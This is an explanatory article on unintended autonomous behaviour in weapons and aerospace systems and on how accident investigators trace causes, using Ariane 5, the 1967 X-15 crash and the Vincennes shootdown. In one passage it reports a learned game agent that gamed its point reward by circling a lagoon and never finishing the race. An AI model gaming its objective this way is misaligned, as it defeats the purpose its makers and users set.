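# Unintended autonomous behaviour in military and aerospace systems, and how its causes are found afterwards

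## What unintended autonomy means and how accidents are investigated

Unintended autonomous behaviour is any action a machine selects and carries out by itself that its designers or operators did not want. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, for example, American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft. Other cases have involved ships, drones and rockets. After each one, a board of inquiry or a group of engineers has had to work out why the machine acted as it did, and some of their conclusions were later revised. In August 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Machine Failing* (2024).

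### Autonomy, automation and failure

People in the field use "autonomy" in several senses. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre counts as autonomous any system that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it, including thermostats and toasters. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines the term more narrowly in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). Under its definition, an autonomous system chooses its actions based on some assessment of its surroundings, while an automated one follows prescriptive rules that allow no deviation.

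That distinction is hard to apply in practice. A missile battery's software may consist entirely of written rules and still assess its surroundings, classify what it detects and pick a target. An intermediate definition works better for studying accidents. Under this definition, a system acts autonomously when it selects and carries out actions without a human command for each one, whether the selection comes from written rules or from training. Automation is a broader term for handing any human task to a machine, even if the machine waits for a command at every step.

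Several research groups have tried to rank machines by "levels of autonomy". The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed many of these schemes in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and found them counter-productive because they focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and operator share the work. Accident investigators have the same reason to distrust these schemes.

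The more control an operator keeps, the sooner they can correct an error. Scharre distinguishes semi-autonomous operation ("human in the loop"), in which the machine performs a task and then waits for approval, from supervised operation ("human on the loop"), in which it continues unless an operator stops it. In fully autonomous operation ("out of the loop"), nobody can intervene in time. He says the damage a faulty system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. American doctrine may be moving toward less operator control. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational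 decisions.

Scharre defines failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. This definition usefully includes failures in which no part has broken. He argues that effective control requires an operator who can predict what the system will do where it is working, and who can correct its behaviour when the prediction is wrong. UNIDIR uses "accident" only for failures that harm people nobody meant to harm, or that harm people at a time or place nobody intended. The definition needs to specify unintended harm because weapons are designed to cause harm.

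### Four ways to act unintended

In the simplest case, a component fails. A sensor sticks or a circuit drops out, and the software acts on the false data it receives. If investigators can find the broken part, they can use it as evidence.

Software can also follow its specification exactly in a situation that nobody foresaw. Scharre calls autonomous systems brittle because they do precisely what they were programmed to do and lack the common sense to depart from their instructions. Because no component has broken, testing each one will find no fault. The Defense Science Board praised the ingenuity of troops, who often used unmanned systems in ways that the engineers had not anticipated, but every new use also puts the software in a situation that its specification may not cover.

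Crews also make mistakes about operating modes. An operating mode is a state of the software that determines which rules apply and what the operator can control. If a crew switches one on by accident, or does not notice that it is on, the system behaves correctly for that mode but not as the crew expects. Ding mentions drone crashes that happened because the buttons for different settings looked too much alike. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the crew of the McCain was running the steering in a backup mode that allowed control to pass from one station to another without anyone intending it.

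A learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, may also have learned something other than what its makers wanted. UNIDIR borrows a definition from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which described machine-learning accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when, among other things, developers specify the wrong objective. OpenAI published a harmless example later that year. Its researchers had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

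Replay, which means feeding recorded inputs back into the same software, helps to tell these cases apart. If a sensor failed, the software will repeat its error on the recorded inputs but behave properly on accurate ones. If the specification was at fault, the error will recur every time, even with accurate inputs. A mode error will recur only if the switches are set as they were. A learned system may well repeat its error too, but no line of code will explain it, so investigators have to look for what in the training produced the response. Accidents often have more than one of these causes, which is one reason competent boards can disagree about the same recording.

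### What American policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. As the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, the directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The Department wanted to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack.

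The 2012 text defined failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". Its list of possible causes includes human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy cyber attacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under this definition, a system that performs as designed but not as intended has still failed, so the text covers brittle or badly trained software as well as broken equipment.

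The Department replaced that text on 25 January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also aims to limit failures and their consequences. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the most recent update in March 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask how the Pentagon would offset the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgement over the use of force.

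In addition to the directive, the Department has its AI Ethical Principles of February 2020, two of which bear directly on accidents. Under "traceable", the people concerned must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it is developed and operates, and its methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. Investigators depend on this for a record to read after an accident. Under "governable", engineers must build AI that fulfils its intended function and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, which determines whether anyone could have stopped the machine in time. The US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the service on technology, also studied unintended behaviours in 2020.

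The principles are still policy. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* described the Department's "Responsible AI" programme as the means of implementing them. It is less clear how binding they are. The programme rests on six tenets that the Pentagon sent out in 2021, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, told NPR that these came in a memo, not a department instruction. Of 64 efforts that the Department had planned under the programme, 29 remained incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The GAO team also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report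 shows* (2026). Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so the survey does not show how fielded weapons are monitored. But monitoring produces many of the logs that an investigator would later want, and officials who do not know whether it will happen cannot be sure that those logs will exist.

A newer rule has stricter record-keeping requirements but a narrower scope. Since 8 September 2026, software teams have had to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records will help people trace a bug to the AI tool that produced it, but they won't show what inputs an AI system received in the field or what it did there.

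### How an investigation runs

Investigations follow much the same order across services and countries. One example is the inquiry into the loss of the first Ariane 5, a European rocket that veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. A board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its findings within seven weeks.

Investigators first secure evidence that could be lost. Some kinds of memory lose their contents without power, recorders overwrite old data, and weather disturbs wreckage. In French Guiana, searchers recovered both of the rocket's inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement, and one held data that had never been radioed to the ground. If there was a crew, interviews also take place early, before witnesses have discussed the event with each other. Investigators ask what people saw on their displays and what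 they believed the machine was doing, since the two often differ.

Investigators build a timeline from the recordings and statements. They have to reconcile the clocks, because a one-second disagreement between two recorders can make an effect appear to come before its cause. The Lions board worked backwards from the break-up. The rocket had broken up because its nozzles swung hard over, and the nozzles swung because the flight computer treated a diagnostic message as flight data. The active reference unit had sent that message because its software had shut down. The software had shut down because it tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit format, and the number was too large. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

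Next, investigators try to reproduce the failure. For Ariane, engineers ran the reference unit's software on a computer with trajectory data from the actual flight, and the same chain of events followed. A counterfactual test repeats the replay with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. The software came from the older Ariane 4, whose flights had in effect already provided such a test. Their horizontal velocities were much lower, and the number had stayed within range. The routine that failed served no purpose after lift-off on the new rocket, so switching it off at that point would have prevented the failure.

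Investigators finish by identifying causal factors and making recommendations. A causal factor is a condition without which, in their judgement, the accident would not have happened or would have been less likely. Besides the conversion error, the Lions board identified a specification that left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, reviews and tests that missed the omission, and a habit among the designers of guarding against little besides random equipment failures. This gave the board more to fix than the conversion error alone. Its recommendations included switching the routine off after lift-off and testing the equipment with realistic flight data.

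This last step, choosing which cause to emphasise, is the one most often overturned later. Investigators can use a replay to show that different software would have changed the outcome, but not to decide whether the software, the training or the schedule deserves the emphasis.

### Safety inquiries and disciplinary ones

Armed forces separate the inquiry meant to prevent the next accident from the one that may lead to discipline, because witnesses who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet. After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force convenes a safety investigation board, which may promise witnesses confidentiality. Commanders may not use what those witnesses say to punish anyone. An accident investigation board then gathers evidence for legal and disciplinary purposes and writes a public report. Both boards receive factual material such as wreckage and flight recordings.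 The confidential statements and the safety board's deliberations stay inside the service, and in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the government could refuse to release such statements under the Freedom of Information Act.

The arrangement probably produces franker testimony, but it leaves outsiders with the less detailed account. Published reports also commonly omit classified performance figures, the rules of engagement and the contractor's source code. Where software chose the action, readers need some of that material to check the board's reasoning, and they seldom get it.

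### Four general explanations

Investigators choose causal factors according to some theory, stated or not, of why accidents happen. The best-known theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody can see, and tightly coupled, so that there is no slack between one event and the next. Such systems need central authority because they are tightly coupled and decisions by people on the spot because they are complex, and no organisation can fully provide both. Ding illustrates the theory with a false alarm in 1979, when training data entered the American missile-warning computers at the same moment as a brief circuit failure at a ground station, and the United States began retaliation measures against a nonexistent Soviet attack. An investigator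 who follows Perrow looks for small faults that combined and for places where the system left people no time to think. Scharre and UNIDIR both apply the theory to autonomous weapons and conclude that careful engineering can reduce the risk of accidents but never remove it. If accidents are inevitable, however, an investigation board can recommend little beyond simplifying the system or doing without it.

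Researchers who study high-reliability organisations start from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with excellent safety records. They often cite the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. They credit a culture in which people defer to expertise, study their own failures and shift authority up or down as the situation demands, even letting experienced operators sidestep a procedure. On this view, investigators should look for unheeded warnings, unreported near misses, and operators who saw the problem but lacked the standing to act. The theory is weakest when a good crew has no way to detect a machine's faults.

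Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes a hierarchy that runs from legislators and managers down to operators and software, in which each level is supposed to keep the one below within safe limits. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls, and accidents follow when the model no longer matches the process. The controller may then fail to give a needed command, give a dangerous one, give one at the wrong time, or apply it for too long. The investigator draws the hierarchy and asks, level by level, what information each controller had and why its action seemed right. The method suits software well because it can explain accidents in which no part broke. However, it does not rank causes, and it has no obvious stopping point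 because the investigator can always examine a higher level.

Ding objects that the theories of normal accidents and high reliability both begin too late, once a system is in service and years after the decisions that matter. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage. The American military has typically bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which requirements, design, coding and testing happen in sequence and the eventual users give feedback near the end. Ding argues that this leads to confusing interfaces, hazards that go undiscovered because the developers do not know how crews will use the system, and known hazards that have become too expensive to fix. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalled of one early Patriot interface that "an insect could land on it even and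 change the settings", but the Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway.

An investigator persuaded by Ding would ask for contracts, requirements documents and old test reports, and would want to know who reported a fault and when. The approach also exposes the common evasion of defining software failure narrowly, as not meeting written requirements. That definition allowed the Navy's report on the McCain to describe the software as having performed flawlessly. But the evidence for the approach as a general theory is modest. Ding tests it on three accidents (the McCain collision, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the cruiser USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988) and one success, the software the Air Force used in the 2021 Kabul airlift, which its developers had built in short cycles with its users. If nearly all military software of the period was built by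 a waterfall process, then nearly every accident would involve such software, whether or not the process was to blame. A comparison with software built in short cycles with users could settle the matter, but Ding has only one such case.

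## The X-15 crash of 1967 and its self-adjusting flight controls

Replay is easiest to trust when a machine always responds to the same inputs in the same way. The third X-15 did not, because its flight controls kept changing their own settings in the air. It was one of three rocket planes that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. On 15 November 1967 it went into a spin near the edge of space, recovered, and broke up in the dive that followed, killing its pilot, Air Force Major Michael Adams. The accident board concentrated on the last two minutes of the flight. Control engineers later blamed the self-adjusting controls, and a team that included NASA authors has since put more weight on an electrical fault and missed warnings.

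### From launch to break-up

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The pilot lit the rocket engine, climbed steeply, coasted through the peak of the climb and glided back to Edwards Air Force Base in California, usually landing about 12 minutes after release. In thick air he steered with the rudder and the two movable halves of the horizontal tail. In very thin air those surfaces had too little air to push against, so small thrusters called reaction controls turned the aircraft. On the third X-15, the right-hand stick controlled the tail and automatically engaged the thrusters, while a left-hand stick controlled the thrusters directly.

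The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* lists eight purposes for the flight, numbered 3-65-97, including solar measurements, a micrometeorite collector and a motor-driven probe. The probe sat in a pod on the right wingtip, and nobody had run it on a high-altitude flight before. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of what followed.

Adams dropped away from the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began arcing. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes and added noise to every channel of data the aircraft radioed to the ground. At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for his instruments and for the computer that supplied his flight data. A few seconds later, with the lights still on, he selected that computer as his source of altitude and speed. He also switched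 his main attitude display to a precision mode, which changed the information it showed.

Adams then rocked the wings for an experiment, banking further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, the automatic functions that oppose unwanted rotation. The flight controller told him he was "right on the heading". The aircraft peaked at about 265,000 feet with its nose about 15 degrees to the right of its path. At 10:33:05 Adams began using the left-hand stick to control the thrusters manually, but he did not correct the drift. At 10:34:01 he reported that he was in a spin. Two seconds later the controller asked him to put an experiment away and turn on a camera.

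Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, place the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound. The aircraft spun through three turns and came out upside down at about 118,000 feet, diving at 45 degrees and Mach 4.7. At 10:34:37, seven seconds after the recovery, the control surfaces began swinging between the limits of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, under loads of about 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

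Even this timeline has a doubtful entry, which puts the largest pieces on the ground four seconds after the break-up began. Other accounts put the break-up at about 65,000 feet. Both cannot be right, because the wreckage would have had to fall at more than twice the highest speed any X-15 reached.

### How the MH-96 set its own gain

The self-adjusting system was the MH-96, which Honeywell had developed for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, an Air Force spaceplane. It was an adaptive controller, a control system that changes its own settings in operation by a fixed rule. The MH-96 adjusted its gain, which determines how far a control surface moves for a given error. At a pitch gain of 0.5, for example, an unwanted rotation of 2 degrees per second would produce 1 degree of tail deflection.

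The best gain depends on the pressure of the oncoming air, which ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot over the flights reviewed in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). A gain that steadies the aircraft in thin air can make it oscillate violently in thick air, where each degree of control-surface deflection has a far greater effect. Engineers could have programmed the gain to follow measured speed and altitude, but they wanted a controller that worked without these measurements or accurate prior knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

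When Adams moved the right-hand stick, the MH-96 fed the movement through a simple electronic model of how an aircraft with good handling would respond. It compared the model's rate of rotation with the aircraft's, multiplied the difference by the gain and used the result to move the control surfaces. The higher the gain, the more closely the aircraft followed the model, up to a critical value at which the loop began to oscillate. Nobody could specify that value in advance for every condition, so the controller raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared and then lowered it.

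That oscillation was a limit cycle, a vibration that keeps itself going at a roughly constant size. In an ideal linear system, an oscillation either dies away or grows without end. Real machinery has slack in its linkages and limits on its movement, and these can stop the growth at some particular size. A small limit cycle was harmless, and the MH-96 used it as a gauge. A filter picked out movement at the frequencies where instability would show, and a circuit compared its size with a preset threshold. In the form that later researchers used to rebuild the controller, the rule was

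*y* = |*G*(δ)| − *k*

where δ is the controller's output, *G* the filter and *k* the threshold. The gain went down when *y* was positive and up when it was negative.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose each cycle multiplies the oscillation by a "loop strength", which is the gain times the effectiveness of the control surfaces. The effectiveness is 2, so the critical gain, at which the loop strength is 1, is 0.50. Small disturbances keep the oscillation from falling below 0.10 degrees. The rule adds 0.05 to the gain when the oscillation is under 0.15 degrees and subtracts 0.10 when it is over.

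| Cycle | Gain | Loop strength | Oscillation (degrees) | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.11 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.13 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.10 | +0.05 |

The gain stays around its critical value and the oscillation stays tiny. Suppose the aircraft then spends a minute in near-vacuum, where the control surfaces have no effect. No oscillation appears, so the gain climbs to its maximum of 1.00. If the aircraft then drops quickly into air where the surfaces' effectiveness is 4, the critical gain is only 0.25 and the loop strength is 4. The oscillation grows from 0.10 degrees to 0.40, 1.44 and 4.61 degrees in three cycles. By then the rule has cut the gain to 0.70, which is still almost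 three times the critical value.

NASA's engineers saw a version of this on the real aircraft. Slack in the mechanical linkages kept small movements from reaching the control surfaces, so the controller had no oscillation to measure and the gain stayed at its maximum well into the descent. The engineers called this "supercritical" operation. Pilots usually did not notice it, and for flights out of the atmosphere they rated the system above the conventional fixed-gain controls on the other two X-15s. The system flew 65 times. In simulator tests, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that no pilot could have controlled it without the system.

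### When the surfaces could not keep up

A control surface can be limited in both how far and how fast it moves. Suppose a controller commands a smooth swing of 10 degrees each way, once a second. This requires a peak speed of 63 degrees per second. A surface limited to 26 degrees per second covers only 13 degrees in each half-second, so it swings 6.5 degrees each way and lags the command by about 0.14 seconds. The delay does more damage than the reduced movement because a damper works by pushing against a rotation, and a push that comes late enough adds to the rotation instead.

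NASA's engineers reported that on two earlier flights the aircraft had briefly become uncontrollable in roll after pilot commands drove the system to its limits. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the quick oscillation that the gain changer was there to detect, so it kept raising the gain. The loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the surfaces reached their rate limit, after which it sustained itself. Because the X-15 used the same two tail surfaces for pitch and roll, saturation in pitch left no capacity for roll control.

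The same engineers thought this had happened again after Adams's spin. With control saturated in one axis and lost in the other, nothing damped the aircraft's motions, and they continued until the loads exceeded its strength. The engineers blamed both the gain changer and the way the MH-96 had been "married" to an existing mechanical control system. Their account of the last 17 seconds is persuasive, but it starts after the spin and does not explain what caused it.

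### The first explanation

The joint Air Force and NASA board reported in January 1968. Barshi and colleagues later reviewed the report and found that the board had mainly analysed events after Adams took the left-hand stick. By then the electrical disturbance had lasted two minutes, the warning lights had come on, the dampers had dropped out and the nose had drifted.

The board considered the role of vertigo and, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, recommended medically screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to it. It also recommended a heading indicator in the control room, which was more useful because the controllers had been reassuring a pilot whose aircraft was turning sideways. The vertigo explanation persisted. *Breaking the Mishap Chain*, a NASA book by Merlin, Bendrick and Holland (2012), still placed the accident under "Physiological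 Factors", although it called the chapter "Screening Versus Design".

Barshi and colleagues treat the vertigo theory as speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments. This does not exclude disorientation in the final minute, but they offer a simpler explanation for his failure to correct the drift. He responded as if the display were in its normal mode, but it was in its precision mode. That would make his failure a mode error of the kind described in the previous section, made by a pilot with failing instruments and a very high workload.

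### The simulation that blamed adaptation

Control engineers drew a different lesson from the crash, citing it as a warning about controllers that adapt without any proof of stability. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives it as an example of the "disastrous consequences" of such designs. Engineers normally certify flight controls by calculating how much extra gain or delay the loop can take before it becomes unstable. Those calculations assume a linear system with fixed settings, but the MH-96 was nonlinear and adjusted its own settings.

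*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (June 2008), describes an attempt to reproduce the accident in simulation. The simulated aircraft had six degrees of freedom, meaning it could move along three axes and rotate about each. They took its aerodynamics from wind-tunnel tests, earlier flights and theory, and modelled the MH-96 from published descriptions. They wrote that recorded data from the crash flight was not available, so they reconstructed the sequence of events largely from the radio transcript.

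To represent the electrical disturbance, the researchers cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80 percent, 80 seconds into the simulated flight. The nose drifted, hovered near 15 degrees and then departed from the planned path as the aircraft passed its peak altitude. The aircraft went into a rapid roll and dive, and the gain-changing circuit oscillated without damping, which prevented it from setting the gain correctly. Unlike in the real flight, the wing-rocking stayed within its planned size and the aircraft never recovered from its spin. The researchers attributed the difference in spin recovery to techniques that only a human pilot would use.

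The resemblance is impressive, but the 80 percent loss is an assumption. The researchers claimed only to have found "sufficient conditions that may have led to the crash". Other conditions might also be sufficient, and their data could not show which had occurred. The MH-96 produced limit cycles by design, so a simulated limit cycle is weak evidence that the simulation has the right cause.

They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller of their own, which they called "provably correct". It rests on a simplified equation for the aircraft's motion near a steady state:

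*ẋ* = *Ax* + *B*Λ sat(δ) + *d*

Here *x* is the aircraft's departure from steady flight, *ẋ* its rate of change, δ the commanded deflection and *d* a constant disturbance. *A* and *B* describe the aircraft, Λ is the unknown share of control effectiveness that remains after damage, and "sat" limits commands to the surface's range. The controller adjusts itself to make the aircraft follow a reference model, but first subtracts the part of the error caused by the surface reaching its limit. Otherwise it would keep increasing its commands in response to an error the surface could not correct. The proof of stability uses Lyapunov's method, in which engineers find a quantity that behaves somewhat like energy and show that it stays within bounds.

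With the same simulated damage, the new controller completed the manoeuvre. The 2008 paper concluded that with such a controller "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception" would have ended safely. That claim goes far beyond what the simulation can support. The equation limits how far a surface moves but not how fast, and the real surfaces in the dive were at their rate limit. The simulation also replaced Adams with an automatic loop that had accurate altitude and speed, so it included neither faulty instruments nor a pilot who could misread them. Even a perfectly stable controller would have carried out the commands of a pilot who was steering by the wrong display.

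*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a journal version, was more careful and described how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash. In 2011 it won the IEEE Control Systems Society's award for the outstanding paper in its magazine.

### NASA reopens the case

By 2014 NASA was planning to put an adaptive controller on its Space Launch System rocket. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the system borrows from the X-15's. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which carries out independent technical reviews, proposed a new study to settle "lingering questions" about how the X-15's systems had failed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports the results.

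The team had better evidence than the university group. The surviving 1968 report included radioed records of the aircraft's attitude and accelerations and of the MH-96's gains in pitch, roll and yaw. According to its cover, officials had to remove the Air Force witnesses' statements before sending the report outside government, but that restriction applied to the testimony and does not explain why the university group lacked the flight data.

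With these records, the NASA team traced the trouble to the wingtip probe. The team named as an underlying cause that managers had not required environmental tests of experimental equipment they considered non-critical to flight. The more immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems and false data. One ground controller had noticed speeds and altitudes that disagreed with the radar, and another had reported a control problem during the wing-rocking. Barshi and colleagues judged that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at these signs.

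Orr and colleagues describe how failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected both the aircraft's motion and Adams's decisions. Barshi and colleagues list two features of the MH-96 as contributing rather than causal factors: its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and an adaptive gain design that let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. Part of the tendency to oscillate came from the controller's filters, not its self-adjustment. Before the MH-96 first flew, the X-15's simpler stability system had set the horizontal tail vibrating at its natural frequency. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so engineers added a deep filter to block signals at that frequency. The filter also delayed other signals, as it would have in a controller with fixed gains, and the delay produced limit cycles. The engineers compromised on a weaker filter and a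 lower range of gains.

Popular accounts that blame the controller are partly right. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) reported that the Honeywell system, the MH-96, made the aircraft oscillate, and the NASA team agrees that these oscillations destroyed it. The dispute is about how far the system's self-adjustment was responsible.

| | Dydek and colleagues | Orr and colleagues, with the wider NASA team |
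|---|---|---|
| Data | Radio transcript, earlier flights, wind-tunnel tests | 1968 board report, radioed flight records including the gains |
| Model | Whole aircraft, rebuilt MH-96, automatic loop as pilot | Simulation of the MH-96, with analysis of power, displays and human decisions |
| Initial fault | One tail surface loses 80 percent of its effect | Arcing probe disturbs the electrical system for 2 minutes 46 seconds |
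| What it reproduces or explains | Drift, departure, spin, limit cycle; no recovery from the spin | Warning lights, unreliable controls and data, missed drift, limit cycle |
| Role of adaptation | Could not cope with the changed aircraft | Contributing factor, not a causal one |

The two accounts disagree most about the tail. In Dydek's model, an 80 percent loss reduces the right surface's useful range from 30 degrees each way to 6. In the NASA timeline, the surfaces swung to the limits of their travel in the last seconds, and the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a large, lasting loss of one surface. The NASA account of what started the accident is much stronger.

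Its decision to rank the MH-96 as only a contributing factor is less well supported. If a causal factor is anything that made the accident more likely, both of the features on the team's list qualify. The gain also controlled when the thrusters fired, and electrical noise could lower it. NASA's engineers had recorded a case where noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched from the automatic thrusters to the manual ones. Noise from the arcing probe may have degraded the system in the same way for Adams, who was trying to fly a precise manoeuvre with thrusters that kept cutting in and out. If so, adaptation contributed to the drift even if it did not cause the final oscillation.

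Each group also had a professional interest in its answer. Boeing sponsored the university work and employed Lavretsky, and the paper offered a replacement controller. Orr was technical lead of the NASA assessment and, according to ACGSC's *X-15 lecture agenda*, became a flight-control specialist on the Space Launch System. These interests don't show which group is right, but they are reasons to trust the records over either team's general view of adaptive control.

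### Replaying a controller that changes

The X-15 case shows that investigators cannot reconstruct the behaviour of a self-adjusting system from its inputs and adjustment rule alone. In the illustration above, the same air and disturbance produce almost no oscillation at a gain of 0.25 and violent oscillation at 1.00. An investigator who knew the rule but not the gain at the start of the descent could obtain either result. The design documents give the gain of a fixed controller, but the gain of an adaptive one has to be recorded in flight.

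NASA's instruments recorded the output of the gain computers, the surface positions, the autopilot's error signals and the pilot's control movements, to within 3 percent of full scale. Engineers could use these recordings to answer the disputed question fairly directly, by replaying the dive with the gains held fixed, and again with the gains free but the filters' delay removed. If the oscillation persists with reasonable fixed gains and disappears without the delay, the filters contributed more to the oscillation than the adaptation did.

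Such a replay must also include the physical parts around the rule, because the slack in the linkages, how fast the control surfaces could move and the delay in the filters all affected how the MH-96 behaved. The 2008 description of the simulation mentions none of these. Although the MH-96 adjusted only three gains, far fewer than the settings inside a trained neural-network controller, Orr and colleagues were still drawing new conclusions about it 47 years after the crash.

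## Aegis cruisers: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

X-15 pilots usually did not notice when their controls had set the gain too high. Sailors on a US Navy cruiser can likewise miss changes that the ship's Aegis combat system makes by itself, such as giving an aircraft a new track number. Two cruiser crews have shot down aircraft they had misidentified. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 crossing the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another.

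Officers ordered both firings, so neither was autonomous. But they relied on information that Aegis had collected, matched and displayed, and they could not see all of the matching.

### What Aegis does and what the crew decides

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Its SPY-1 radar detects and follows an object, and the computers open a numbered track for it and update its position, course, speed and altitude. They also send identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, attach the replies to tracks, and exchange tracks with other ships over a radio data link. The system takes these steps without a separate command for each, so they count as autonomous actions, although none of them directly harms anyone.

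The crew decides what the object is and whether to attack it. According to the Navy's inquiry report, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large contact from a small one and needed other clues to distinguish an airliner from a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Jeffrey Ding notes in *Machine Failing* that Aegis could run much of the sequence from tracking to launch automatically. On 3 July, however, the captain turned a firing key and a missile supervisor pressed a button before any missile left the launcher.

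The crew fought the ship from a room called the combat information centre. Four large screens there showed the senior officers a map of the tracks but could not display altitude. To find an aircraft's altitude, a sailor had to "hook" its track (select it on a console) and read the figure from a small display. The display did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the sailor had to compare readings taken at different times to find out. A separate device, the remote control indicator, showed IFF replies that the computers had not necessarily matched to any track.

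### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iranian small boats shot at the Vincennes's helicopter, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on the boats. Flight 655 took off for Dubai during this gun battle. It left at 06:47, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. The cruiser's radar detected it within the same minute, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy".

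The ship began radio warnings at 06:49 on a military distress frequency and at 06:50 on the civilian one. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably not listening, because he was busy with the climb and two air traffic controllers. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were addressed to.

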